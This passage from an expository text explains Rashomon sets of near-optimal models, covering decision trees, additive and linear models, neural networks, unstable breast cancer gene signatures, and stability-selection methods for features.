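TreeFARMS requires a tolerance, ε, to be set in advance, but it is hard to predict how many trees a given tolerance will admit. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, found that getting ten trees from a thyroid disease dataset required an ε of 16%, while 13% was enough to get a million from a heart scan dataset. Their algorithm, SORTD, produces trees in order from best to worst objective value, so an analyst can stop after any number and know that no better tree is missing.

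SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each group of cases and extends it only when needed. In the example with two symptoms, the group without A has subtrees that score 0.10 and 0.11 (lower is better), and the group with A has one that scores 0.08. The best tree that starts with A therefore scores 0.18, and the next scores 0.19. The trees that start with B score 0.18 and 0.21. SORTD merges the lists for A and B by repeatedly taking the remaining tree with the lowest score. When both sides of a split have several subtrees, it first pairs the best from each side, then tries replacing either one with the next on its list.

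For the last two levels of a tree, SORTD counts how often each pair of features occurs among the positive and negative cases. It then computes the error of every small subtree from these counts instead of splitting the data repeatedly. On 30 datasets, it was up to about 100 times as fast as TreeFARMS for typical problems and used much less memory. For one dataset with 92 yes-or-no features and trees of up to four levels, the average time fell from 34 minutes to 3 seconds.

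SORTD can also list regression trees, which predict numbers, but two subtrees rarely have exactly the same squared error, so storing tied subtrees together helps less. On a dataset of just 768 buildings, listing a million trees with four levels took about 80 to 90 seconds. With five levels, it exceeded the five-minute limit.

### How many trees are enough?

Arslan and colleagues also tested whether an analyst needs a long list of trees to rank features by importance. They removed each feature in turn, listed the best trees again and measured how much the objectives rose. They did this for the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000 on 29 datasets, using 20 bootstrap samples of each. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated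 ones score about 0.

| Dataset | Best tree against best 10,000 | Best 100 against best 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| Congressional voting | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| HTRU2 (pulsar signals) | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| FICO | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 0.42 | 0.88 |

On the bank data, the best tree's feature ranking was slightly closer to the reverse of the long list's ranking than to the ranking itself. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because removing a feature that the best tree doesn't use leaves the tree's objective unchanged. All the unused features therefore tie at zero, and a small tree leaves many unused.

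A hundred trees were usually enough to find the most important features. On 26 of the 29 datasets, at least four of their top five features matched the top five from 10,000 trees, compared with 19 datasets for the single best tree. (The paper calls this measure a Jaccard index, but its values fit the share of features in common.) Full rankings were less reliable. With 100 trees, τ reached 0.7 on only 17 datasets, up from five with one tree. On HTRU2 it was 0.21, although the top five features were the same.

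These results concern importance summed over a list, so they don't show that 100 trees are enough to find the lowest and highest importance in the whole set. The best 100 trees may all use a variable that the 5,000th tree doesn't use.

### Ellipsoids for additive models

Additive models combine the two problems, since an analyst has to choose both the features and their weights. An additive model gives each feature its own curve, called a shape function, and adds the curves' values to make a prediction. If each curve is a series of steps, the weights are the heights of the steps. A sparse model uses only a few features or steps.

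With the features and steps fixed, the good weights for a yes-or-no outcome don't form an exact ellipsoid, because the usual loss is not quadratic. Near its lowest point it is almost quadratic, however, so with H for the loss's matrix of second derivatives and w* for the best weights, the set is roughly

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2ε

A simple check uses a model that predicts the same risk for everyone when 10% of cases are positive. At a tolerance of 0.01 in the logistic loss, the approximation includes predicted risks from 6.5% to 15.1%. The correct range is 6.3% to 14.8%.

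Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate the set of good models for one choice of features with an ellipsoid, then use that ellipsoid to approximate the sets for many other choices. An analyst can then look for a good model that meets extra conditions. For example, if predicted risk must never fall with age, each step of the age curve must be at least as high as the one before. These conditions are linear in the weights, so it is easy to check whether any point in the ellipsoid meets them. If a fitted curve jumps suddenly at one age, the analyst can also look for an equally good model without the jump. Finding one would be a reason not to read the jump as a fact about ageing.

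### Listing sets of features for linear models

A complete list has to cover every choice of features, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten from 1,000. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) uses branch and bound to search these choices for linear models, including logistic regression. The algorithm decides whether to include each feature, one at a time. After each decision, it computes a lower limit on the loss of every model consistent with the decisions so far. To compute this limit, it lets the undecided features be partly included, which turns the choice into a problem that standard methods can solve.

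To find only the best model, the algorithm discards a branch when the branch's lower limit on loss is no better than the lowest loss found so far. To list all the good models, it discards a branch only when that limit exceeds (1 + ε) times the lowest loss. As the search finds better models, the threshold falls and the algorithm removes earlier entries that no longer qualify. An analyst can also ask for only the best N sets of features. The algorithm is guaranteed to return the best N, but it may leave out other good sets.

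The list has one entry per set of features, with the best weights for that set. This keeps the list finite but leaves out the other good weights for the same features. For linear regression, the exact ellipsoid contains those weights, so a list of feature sets with an ellipsoid for each would describe every good sparse model.

On one data-centre GPU, the method took about eight minutes to prove which ten-feature logistic regression was best in simulated data with 1,000 features and 1,000 cases. With 500 features and 500 cases it took 72 minutes, because having fewer cases made the candidates harder to tell apart. These times are for finding one model, and listing near-optimal models as well takes longer because the algorithm can discard fewer branches.

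In the best 1,000 feature sets for the larger simulation, nearly all the most common features had generated the outcome. The main exception was feature 599, which appeared in place of its neighbour, feature 600. The two had a correlation of 0.9 and similar importance scores. A model proven to have the lowest loss on a sample may therefore still contain the wrong variables, and a long list of good models can show which variables are nearly interchangeable.

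### Sampling neural networks

Nobody can list all the good neural networks for a realistic task. Their weights vary continuously, the loss surface has many separate low points, and there are no practical lower bounds on the loss that would rule out most of the candidates. Researchers therefore work with a sample, which they usually collect in one of three ways.

The most direct method is to retrain the network with different random seeds and keep the versions whose loss is within the tolerance. This takes a lot of compute and finds only the solutions that the training procedure tends to reach. On the four-tile images of Teney and colleagues, training reached the same solution every time.

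Dropout requires much less computation. The researcher trains one network, randomly switches off some of its units, and keeps the altered network if its loss is still low enough, so new candidates need no further training. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) reports that this was 20 to 5,000 times as fast as the methods it was compared with, and gave better estimates of how much good models' predictions differ. The paper did not test how well dropout captures differences in explanations.

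Dropout can find a very different model, as the two-predictor regression shows. If we remove x2 from the equation with weights of 0.5 and double the remaining weight to compensate, as dropout normally does at a rate of one half, we get ŷ = x1, which is only 2.5% worse. But every network found this way is a reduced version of the original network, so dropout will not find a solution that needs features the original never learned to detect.

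The third way is to change the weights slightly. Random changes explore the set of good models poorly when it is long and thin. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of s to both weights in the regression, the loss rises by 2s² on average. To stay within a tolerance of 0.025 on average, s can be at most about 0.11, but some good models have weights that differ from the starting point by 0.5. The noise has to be small because the loss rises quickly in the steep direction, so it rarely moves the weights far along the flat one. The problem is worse with millions of weights. A researcher can do better by choosing the changes deliberately, for example by following the gradient that most alters one prediction while keeping the overall loss within the tolerance. This search still starts from one network, so it can miss good models elsewhere.

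Even a perfectly random sample can miss rare models. If 1% of the good models ignore a variable, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 300. The methods used for neural networks don't sample evenly, so a larger sample may not help. Decision trees give some idea of how many good models can be missed, because the full list is available for comparison. On COMPAS, random forests and resampling each found fewer than one in a thousand of the good trees.

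## Why do cancer studies report different prognostic genes?

In the early 2000s, several research groups used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, to look for genes that predict whether a breast cancer will spread. Each group published a gene signature, a list of genes whose measured activity predicts a patient's outcome or class. The signatures worked reasonably well but had very few genes in common. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) report in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* that one group's signature had 456 genes and another's had 231, but only 17 genes were in both. The 456-gene signature had only two genes in common with a third group's.

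The groups had studied different patients with different equipment and different statistics, and any of these could have caused the mismatch. Ein-Dor and colleagues removed all three differences by applying one method to one dataset. The data came from the Dutch study that produced the best-known signature, a list of 70 genes now the basis of the commercial test MammaPrint. After dropping genes whose activity hardly varied, the team had data on 5,852 genes from 96 patients.

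### One dataset, many gene lists

The Dutch method ranks genes by the correlation between their activity and the patient's outcome, which counts as good if the cancer does not spread within five years. It builds a classifier from the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues found that 1,234 genes were associated with outcome, at a threshold that should keep false discoveries to about 10%.

The team then ranked the genes on 77 patients, built classifiers from successive groups of 70 genes, and tested them on the other 19 patients. Seven other groups predicted as well as the top 70, including one made up of genes ranked 701 to 770. These lower groups included known cancer genes, such as NRAS at rank 260, so anyone who looked for drug targets only in the top 70 would have missed them.

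Nineteen patients are too few to show that two classifiers are equally accurate. If a classifier errs on 30% of patients, its error rate measured on 19 patients has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The team repeated the comparison on 1,000 random splits of the patients. In more than 70% of the splits, at least one group of lower-ranked genes did as well as the top 70. This is still a lenient test, because each split includes many groups that might match the top 70 by luck. Lower-ranked genes clearly help to predict outcome, but a larger study might find that some groups predict slightly better than others.

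Resampling the patients gives stronger evidence that the list itself is unstable. When the team drew 77 of the 96 patients at random, any two draws had at least 58 patients in common, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. Bootstrap samples, in which the same patient can appear more than once, imitate separate studies better, and their lists shared only 12.2 genes on average. Two lists of 70 genes chosen at random from 5,852 would share about 0.8. Separate studies would probably agree even less than the bootstrap samples, because a gene that happens to rank high among these 96 patients has an advantage in every sample drawn from them.

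### Why the ranking changes

The leading genes had correlations with outcome between 0.3 and 0.5. With 77 patients, sampling gave each correlation a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the noise was large compared with the differences between genes. If two genes have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 and their noise is independent, the weaker gene will rank higher in 36% of studies, and a real ranking contains hundreds of genes this close together.

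The overlap between two lists depends on each gene's chance of making the list. If gene i has a probability p_i of reaching the top 70 in any one sample, the expected number of genes that two independent samples share is

p1² + p2² + p3² + ...

summed over all the genes. The probabilities themselves always add up to 70. If 70 genes were certain to make the list, the two samples would share all 70. If 400 genes each had a 17.5% chance, they would share 400 × 0.175² = 12.25, which is almost exactly what the bootstrap samples shared. The real probabilities are unequal, but the comparison gives an idea of how many genes were competing for the 70 places.

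The noise falls only with the square root of the number of patients. Ranking the two genes correctly 95% of the time would take about 1,700 patients. In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) developed a mathematical method for calculating this kind of requirement for whole lists. They concluded that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes.

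Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, checked the estimate by pooling 1,372 patients from eight breast cancer datasets. Lists of the top 100 genes overlapped by 1.33% on average when each list came from 100 patients, and by 16.56% when each came from 600. Kim considers this consistent with the 2006 calculation, which predicted a 20% overlap with 500 to 800 patients. However, two random samples of 600 from the same 1,372 patients share about 260 patients, so gene lists from separate studies of that size would probably overlap less.

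This instability is statistical, in Parikh's sense, and would shrink with more data. But even a stable ranking could leave out important genes. Ein-Dor and colleagues suggested in 2005 that breast cancer may have subgroups in which different genes control whether the tumour spreads. Such a gene would correlate strongly with outcome in its own subgroup and weakly elsewhere, so it might never rank near the top in a mixed group of patients, however large.

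### Random gene sets and cell proliferation

Many cancer studies use signatures to argue that a biological mechanism matters in patients. Researchers study the mechanism in mice or cultured cells, find genes whose activity changes with it, and show that these genes predict survival in patients. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this argument with signatures unrelated to cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the brains of mice that had lost fights, and one from skin cells at different places on the body. All three predicted survival in a group of 295 Dutch breast cancer patients.

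Venet and colleagues compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 failed to beat 95% of the random sets, the usual standard for doing better than random. (28 is the count in the paper's abstract; according to the main text, 18 passed, which would leave 29.) Eleven did worse than the median random set. Most of the published signatures predicted survival, but so did more than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes.

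The team's explanation is cell proliferation, the rate at which a tumour's cells divide, which doctors have long known predicts outcome in breast cancer. They built an index of proliferation from the 131 genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a gene involved in copying DNA, across 36 normal tissues. They used no tumour or survival data to choose these genes. Even so, 58% of the genes on the microarray correlated with the index in the breast cancer patients.

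A weak correlation in each gene is enough to make a large random set informative. Suppose each gene has a correlation of a with proliferation, and the genes are otherwise unrelated. The average activity of k genes then has a correlation with proliferation of

a / √( a² + (1 − a²)/k )

With a = 0.2, this is 0.54 for 10 genes and 0.90 for 100. Averaging cancels the variation specific to each gene and leaves the variation they share. This is also why deleting known cell-division genes from a signature doesn't remove the effect of proliferation. When Venet and colleagues deleted them from a published stem-cell signature, the remaining genes were still much more strongly correlated with the index than genes in general.

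When the team subtracted from each gene's activity the part that the index predicted, most signatures lost nearly all their association with survival. To check that the subtraction had not damaged the data, they repeated it after shuffling the index among patients, and the associations remained. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* had already found that, of 524 genes individually associated with survival, 71% were strongly coexpressed with proliferation.

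Venet and colleagues stress that these results do not prove that proliferation drives the disease. A mechanism can still matter even if its association with survival disappears after adjusting for proliferation. If it makes cancer worse by speeding up cell division, the adjustment will remove its real effect as well. The results for random gene sets are evidence against inferring that a mechanism matters in patients just because the genes derived from it predict survival.

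*Prognostic signatures in breast cancer* (Ng, Weigelt and colleagues, 2012), a published response, accepted this conclusion and added that a signature may still be clinically useful even if it gives no insight into mechanism. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues, 2019) argued instead that the random sets that predict survival must contain information. The researchers scored genes by how often they appeared in such sets and spread the scores through a network of protein interactions. The top gene was TAT, which nobody had reported as important in breast cancer. They found that TAT was less active in tumours and suggested that it may suppress them. This is again an inference from association, and testing it would require an experiment that changes TAT's activity.

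### Do different signatures agree about patients?

A doctor deciding on chemotherapy needs an accurate prediction and may not care which genes it uses. *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2006) applied five predictors to the same 295 tumours. Four gave mostly the same predictions for individual patients, although their gene lists barely overlapped. The 70-gene signature and the Recurrence Score, a 21-gene test sold as Oncotype DX, agreed on 77% to 81% of patients.

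This comparison may be too favourable because, as *Comparison of prognostic gene expression signatures for breast cancer* points out, researchers had used the same 295 tumours to develop some of the gene sets. That study tested three signatures on independent patients, and they predicted the spread of the disease about equally well. In *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures*, Reyal, van Vliet and colleagues (2008) applied nine signatures to 1,127 tumours. The nine performed very similarly, but all nine agreed on the outcome group for only half the tumours.

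The two results are closer than they look, because nine signatures are much less likely to all agree than two are. Suppose each signature independently departs from a shared classification for 7% of patients. Any two signatures would then agree on 87% of patients, but all nine would agree on only about 52%. When signatures disagree about a patient, the prediction depends on which test the doctor orders, which is called predictive multiplicity.

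Kim found that consistent predictions for patients require much less data than consistent gene lists. Classifiers trained on different random samples of 100 patients gave the same prediction 83.3% of the time, rising to 94.61% with samples of 300. One reason is that these classifiers used every gene that passed a significance test, not just the top 100, so chance differences between individual genes mattered less. Even classifiers that nearly always agreed were wrong for about a third of patients. The lowest average error rate in the study was 34.66%, with equal numbers of good and poor outcomes.

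Even so, a signature can be accurate enough to guide treatment. The MINDACT trial, which enrolled more than 6,000 women, tested whether the 70-gene signature MammaPrint could identify patients who can safely go without chemotherapy. Among women whose tumours were high-risk by clinical criteria but low-risk by the signature, about 95% of those who went without chemotherapy were alive and free of distant metastases five years later. The trial supports using the test, but it did not compare these 70 genes with the next 70, so it is not evidence that these genes predict better than others. Another signature, with 17 genes, shares only one gene with Oncotype DX and none with MammaPrint. *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer* reports that the 17-gene signature performs about as well as those two, and concludes that the problem has many equivalent solutions.

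### From single genes to gene sets

If different signatures contain different genes from the same biological processes, then analysing whole processes should give more stable results. Abraham, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2010) tried this in *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics*, using 5,414 published gene sets. Some sets contain genes with a common function, and others contain genes that tend to be active together. For each patient, they replaced the activity of individual genes with a summary of each set, such as the average activity of its genes. They then trained classifiers on each of five breast cancer datasets and tested them on the other four.

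The gene sets predicted no better than single genes, with a best AUC of about 0.7 for both, but their rankings were more stable. When the team compared the top-ranked genes from all five datasets, no gene appeared in every list until the lists were about 130 genes long. Some gene sets appeared in all five lists within fewer than ten entries. The top sets also changed rank less than the top genes when the team resampled a single dataset.

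This stability comes partly from averaging, which cancels noise in individual genes, and partly from having fewer candidates to rank. The top ten sets were also very similar to one another. Each consisted of genes whose activity follows that of one particular gene, and nearly all were related to cell division. The stable finding is therefore that proliferation predicts outcome, which was already known. When Abraham and colleagues analysed tumours that lacked both oestrogen receptors and high levels of the growth-promoting protein HER2, the top sets were different and included some related to the immune response. So a process that dominates the ranking for all patients may matter less in a particular subgroup.

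Even with better rankings for gene sets, the published gene lists may have pointed to different processes. Drier and Domany (2011) tested this for the 70-gene signature and a 76-gene signature from Rotterdam in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?*. They looked for processes with more genes on each list than chance would explain, and corrected for the many overlapping processes they tested. Only cell proliferation was significantly represented in both lists.

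Drier and Domany also explain why earlier researchers had reported more agreement. In one paper, several "shared" pathways each contained just one gene from the 70-gene list. One of these pathways has 8 of the 11,342 genes on the microarray, and a random list of 50 genes would include at least one of them about 3.5% of the time. The paper reported the chance of including more than one, which is about 0.05%, and this made the result look highly significant. After correction for the 552 pathways tested, a probability of 3.5% is not evidence that the pathway is shared.

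Shared processes are hard to detect from short gene lists, so the two signatures may have more in common than this test could show. Drier and Domany think the full datasets probably reflect a few common pathways, but they object that nobody had shown this for the published lists.

### The penalty and the averaged gene panel

Larger datasets have not solved the problem. *Gene signatures for cancer research* (Liu, He and Chicco, 2024) still lists the small overlap between signatures as one of the obstacles to using them in the clinic. Researchers now often fit many models and average their explanations, hoping the average will be more reliable than any one model's. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) examines how this averaging affects which genes they report.

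The task was to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, which is much easier than predicting a patient's outcome. The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection covering many types of cancer, and included the 1,000 genes whose activity varied most. Bensmail split the patients into training and test groups in 100 ways. For each split, she fitted 100 logistic regressions, each with a different strength of penalty on the squared weights, for a total of 10,000 models. Such a regression has only one best solution for a given dataset and penalty, so models from the same split differ only because of the penalty.

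Average accuracy was about 98.4%, with a difference of only 0.21 percentage points between the models with strong and weak penalties. Their explanations differed much more. The table shows how often each of five genes was among the 50 most important, according to LIME, a method that explains a prediction by making small random changes to the input.

| Gene | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
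| HMGCS2 | 73 of 100 splits | 0 |
| CLDN8 | 100 | 27 |
| MMP13 | 100 | 100 |
| CHGA | 0 | 64 |
| CCK | 2 | 87 |

The strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits, so the small difference in accuracy is consistent. The two groups count as equally good at a tolerance of one percentage point, but not under a rule that admits only models that are indistinguishable on the data.

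A linear example shows why the penalty changes the explanation. Suppose again that only x2 affects the outcome, and that x1 has a 0.99 correlation with x2. With a very weak penalty and plenty of data, the weights on x1 and x2 are close to 0 and 1. A moderate penalty moves weight from x2 to x1, so the weights might be about 0.43 and 0.52. A very strong penalty shrinks both towards zero, and their ratio approaches the ratio of the two variables' covariances with the outcome, which is 0.99 to 1. A strong penalty therefore favours genes that track the outcome individually, while a weak one favours genes that add information beyond what the other genes provide. The results fit this account. Of the 12 genes most specific to strong penalties, 10 separated tumour from normal tissue in the same direction at a majority of the 30 sites that supplied enough samples. Only 5 of the 12 genes most specific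 to weak penalties did so.

Bensmail then simulated 50 analysts. Each took ten splits and a grid of ten penalty settings, averaged the explanations of the resulting 100 models, and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports, because only one of the ten settings was in the range of strong penalties where that gene matters most. In 43 of the 50 reports, the averaged explanation matched none of the 100 models' own explanations, because it combined genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any of them did.

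Changing the range of penalty strengths changed which genes the models identified as important. Bensmail compared a grid centred on strong penalties with one centred on weak penalties, using the same data splits for both. The models' average accuracy differed by 0.06 percentage points between the grids. But if an analyst had set aside 25 genes that were important throughout and chosen ten others under each grid for laboratory study, the two selections would have shared only 2.4 genes on average. Reporting only genes that recur across models did not solve the problem, because requiring a gene to appear in at least 70% of an analyst's models excluded all 11 genes found reliably only under the strongest penalties.

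It is less clear whether the different lists reflect different biology. Bensmail tested 200 lists, two from each split, with one from each end of the penalty range. Only one list contained significantly more genes from any known process than expected by chance. The test could detect a group of 30 related genes but missed a group of 8, so it would have overlooked a process involving few genes.

Other choices analysts make have similar effects. Bensmail cites Crawford and colleagues (2024), who found that the choice of fitting algorithm and penalty affected which genes were selected without a matching change in accuracy. Bontonou and colleagues (2025) found that different kinds of classifier reached similar accuracy on Cancer Genome Atlas data but had substantially different top genes, and that lower-ranked genes could also predict well.

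Bensmail proposes showing how far an averaged gene list departs from the models behind it by comparing the list with each model's own top genes and reporting the largest overlap. With the penalty grid, the largest overlap was about 41 of 50 genes. In a reconstruction of a published biomarker study, refitted on 20 resampled versions of its data, it was only 23 of 50, and no gene on the averaged list was among the top 50 in all 20 models.

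## Which selected features survive resampling?

Averaging explanations over many models can produce a gene list that matches none of them, as Bensmail found. Another approach is to repeat the selection on random parts of the data and keep only the features that appear nearly every time. This removes many features that were selected by chance in one sample. When features are correlated, however, the method can drop a relevant feature, and it can keep an irrelevant one no matter how many cases there are.

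### Why the lasso's choices jump

Most research on this approach uses the lasso, the form of regression that sets many weights to zero. With standardised features, it finds the weights b1, b2 and so on that minimise

½ × mean squared error + λ × (|b1| + |b2| + ...)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A feature stays out of the model if its covariance with the model's errors is no larger than λ, because the gain in accuracy from using it would not cover the penalty.

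In the two-predictor example, x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.95 and equal true weights. Suppose that in one sample the covariance with the outcome is 1.00 for x1 and 0.95 for x2. With λ = 0.5, the lasso gives x1 a weight of 1.00 − 0.5 = 0.5. The covariance of x2 with the remaining errors is then 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is below 0.5, so x2 gets no weight. In a sample with the two covariances swapped, the lasso selects x2 and drops x1. At this penalty, a gap of about 0.024 between the covariances is enough to exclude the weaker predictor. With 50 cases, the gap has a standard error of about 0.045, so the lasso will select only one predictor in more than half of such samples.

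### Scoring stability

To measure how much a selection varies, an analyst can select features on many resampled datasets and compare the resulting sets. A common score for two sets is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index tends to be higher for larger sets, even when the selection ignores the data. Two random selections of 80 features from 100 have an index of about 0.67, while two random selections of 8 have an index of about 0.04.

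The consistency index, which *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) reports next to the Jaccard index, corrects for chance. Two random sets of k features out of d share k²/d features on average. If the sets actually share r features, the index is

(r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

which averages 0 for random selection and is 1 for identical sets. The 70-gene lists that Ein-Dor and colleagues drew from bootstrap samples, which shared 12.2 of 5,852 genes on average, score 0.16.

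This index needs sets of equal size, but the lasso can select a different number of features each time. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, set out five requirements for a stability measure. It should work for sets of any size, fall as the selection varies more, have fixed limits, reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and have a constant expected value under random selection. None of the 15 existing measures they examined met all five, so they proposed

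Φ = 1 − (average of s_f² over all d features) / ( (k̄/d) × (1 − k̄/d) )

where k̄ is the average number of selected features. If feature f appears in a share p_f of the M sets, then s_f² = M/(M − 1) × p_f × (1 − p_f), which is the variance of its selection. The denominator is the variance that each feature would have if the method picked features at random.

Suppose a method selects two of six features on each of four resampled datasets:

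| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share p_f | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance s_f² | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average variance is 0.67/6 = 0.11, and the denominator is (2/6) × (4/6) = 0.22, so Φ is 0.5. If the same choices came from 60 candidate features, Φ would be 0.66, because random sets would agree less often. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a rule of thumb from research on agreement between raters, in which values above 0.75 are excellent and values below 0.4 are poor.

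If B and C are near copies, all four sets contain almost the same information, and a score of 0.5 exaggerates the instability. Some measures therefore count a swap between similar features as partial agreement. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several of these measures on all 16,384 possible pairs of sets drawn from seven features, and all differed strongly from the unadjusted measure. An analyst who wants to know whether the same kind of information recurs may prefer an adjusted score, but the swap between B and C matters to someone choosing one gene to study in the laboratory.

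### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned resampling into a way of choosing features:

1. Draw half of the cases at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso, or any other selection method, on that half and record which features it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep every feature that appears in at least a share π of the half-samples, where π is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

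If the analyst tries a range of penalties, each feature's share at its most favourable penalty counts.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated stability selection with data on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, which broke any link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. The ordinary lasso, with its penalty set by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

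The method also limits the expected number of false selections. If p is the number of features and q is the average number that the lasso selects from a half-sample, at any of the penalties tried, then

expected false selections ≤ q² / ( (2π − 1) × p )

With p = 1,000, q = 28 and π = 0.9, the limit is 784 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.98. Lowering π to 0.6 raises the limit to 3.92.

The proof considers splits of the data into two halves. Under the assumptions below, the probability that the lasso selects a given noise feature (one unrelated to the outcome once the relevant features are known) from a half-sample is at most q/p, or 2.8%. The two halves of a split have no cases in common, so the probability that the lasso selects the feature from both is at most 0.028² = 0.000784. A feature selected from at least 90% of half-samples must be selected from both halves in at least 80% of splits. By Markov's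 inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average, the probability that a noise feature does this is at most 0.000784/0.8 = 0.00098. Summed over 1,000 features, the expected number of noise features that reach the 90% threshold is therefore at most 0.98.

The limit of q/p depends on two assumptions. The first, that the lasso does no worse than random guessing, is easy to accept. The second is that the noise features are exchangeable, meaning that the lasso is equally likely to select any of them. The second assumption fails if only some of the noise features are correlated with real ones.

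Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on two real sets of features where exchangeability probably fails. They simulated the outcomes so that they knew which features mattered. They report that false selections stayed at the intended level, which they give as 2.5, although their formula gives 4 for the settings they describe. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) found that the bound is less reliable for more complicated selection methods. With the limit set to 1, the average number of false selections was 0.20 for the lasso, 1.27 for the group lasso, which selects features in predefined groups, and 4.95 for a method with a more complex structure.

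### Weaker assumptions and tighter bounds

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, changed the procedure slightly to run the selection on both halves of every split. This let them prove a bound that holds for any number of splits and needs neither exchangeability nor the assumption about random guessing. In the example the limit is still 0.98, but it now applies to features that the lasso would select from at most 2.8% of half-samples if each were drawn from fresh data, rather than to noise features as such. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a noise feature that the lasso would select more often than that.

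Shah and Samworth also tightened the bound by assuming that, for each rarely selected feature, the share of splits in which both halves select it has a distribution with a single peak. With 50 splits, this assumption lowers the limit in the example from 0.98 to 0.34. A stricter assumption about the distribution's shape lowers it further. With a tighter bound, an analyst can lower the threshold π and keep more features for the same limit on errors.

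Stability selection often misses features that affect the outcome. In *Integrated path stability selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) simulated data with 200 cases and 1,000 features, 20 of which affected the outcome. The lasso with cross-validation found about 14 of the 20 but also selected more than 50 features that had no effect. The existing forms of stability selection usually made no false selections but found few of the 20.

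Their own method, IPSS, replaces a feature's highest share across penalties with an average across penalties. One version averages (2x − 1)², where x is the share of half-samples that include the feature, and counts any share below a half as zero. With a single penalty, B splits and a threshold of τ for this score, the limit on expected false selections is

( q²/(Bp) + (B − 1)·q⁴/(B·p³) ) / τ

A share of 0.9 gives a score of 0.64. With 50 splits and the same p and q as before, the limit is about 0.025 instead of 0.98.

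The stronger bound requires the stronger assumption that the lasso selects any given noise feature in all four halves of two random splits with probability at most (q/p)⁴. The splits reuse the same cases, so a noise feature that looks useful by luck in one split tends to look useful in the next. The assumption can therefore hold only if the lasso selects noise features less often than the average feature. It fails if no feature is related to the outcome and the lasso is equally likely to select any of them. Melikechi and Miller ran 24 simulation experiments, all with at least ten real features. In nearly all of them, IPSS came closer to the target number of false selections than the older methods and found more real features.

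They also applied all the methods to two cancer datasets. One compares 40 colon tumours with 22 normal samples, and the other relates protein levels in 351 prostate cancer patients to the share of cancerous cells in each sample. The target was an average of 0.5 false selections for the colon data and one for the prostate data.

| Method | Colon: genes selected (of 1,908) | Prostate: proteins selected (of 125) |
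|---|---|---|
| Meinshausen and Bühlmann | 1 | 4 |
| Shah and Samworth, single peak | 2 | 4 |
| Shah and Samworth, stricter shape | 7 | 5 |
| IPSS, squared | 11 | 8 |
| IPSS, cubed | 16 | 10 |

The number of "stable" colon cancer genes ranges from 1 to 16 on the same data, depending on the bound. Melikechi and Miller found published links to the relevant cancer for every feature IPSS selected. This is weak support for the selections, because a great many genes are associated with cancer in some way.

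A limit on false selections doesn't make the selected set as a whole stable. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, calculated Φ for the sets that the lasso selects from the half-samples, and found poor values on two datasets. On a version of the vitamin B2 data with 71 samples, Φ settled slightly above 0.2, and the most frequently selected gene appeared in only 61% of half-samples. On data on gene activity in the eyes of 120 rats, Φ was about 0.15.

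A low Φ can also come from noise features alone. Nouraie and Muller simulated 50 cases with 500 predictors, two of which mattered. At the penalty that cross-validation favoured, Φ was poor, yet both real predictors appeared in at least 99.4% of half-samples. It is therefore worth reporting the share of half-samples in which each feature appears, along with Φ.

### Split votes

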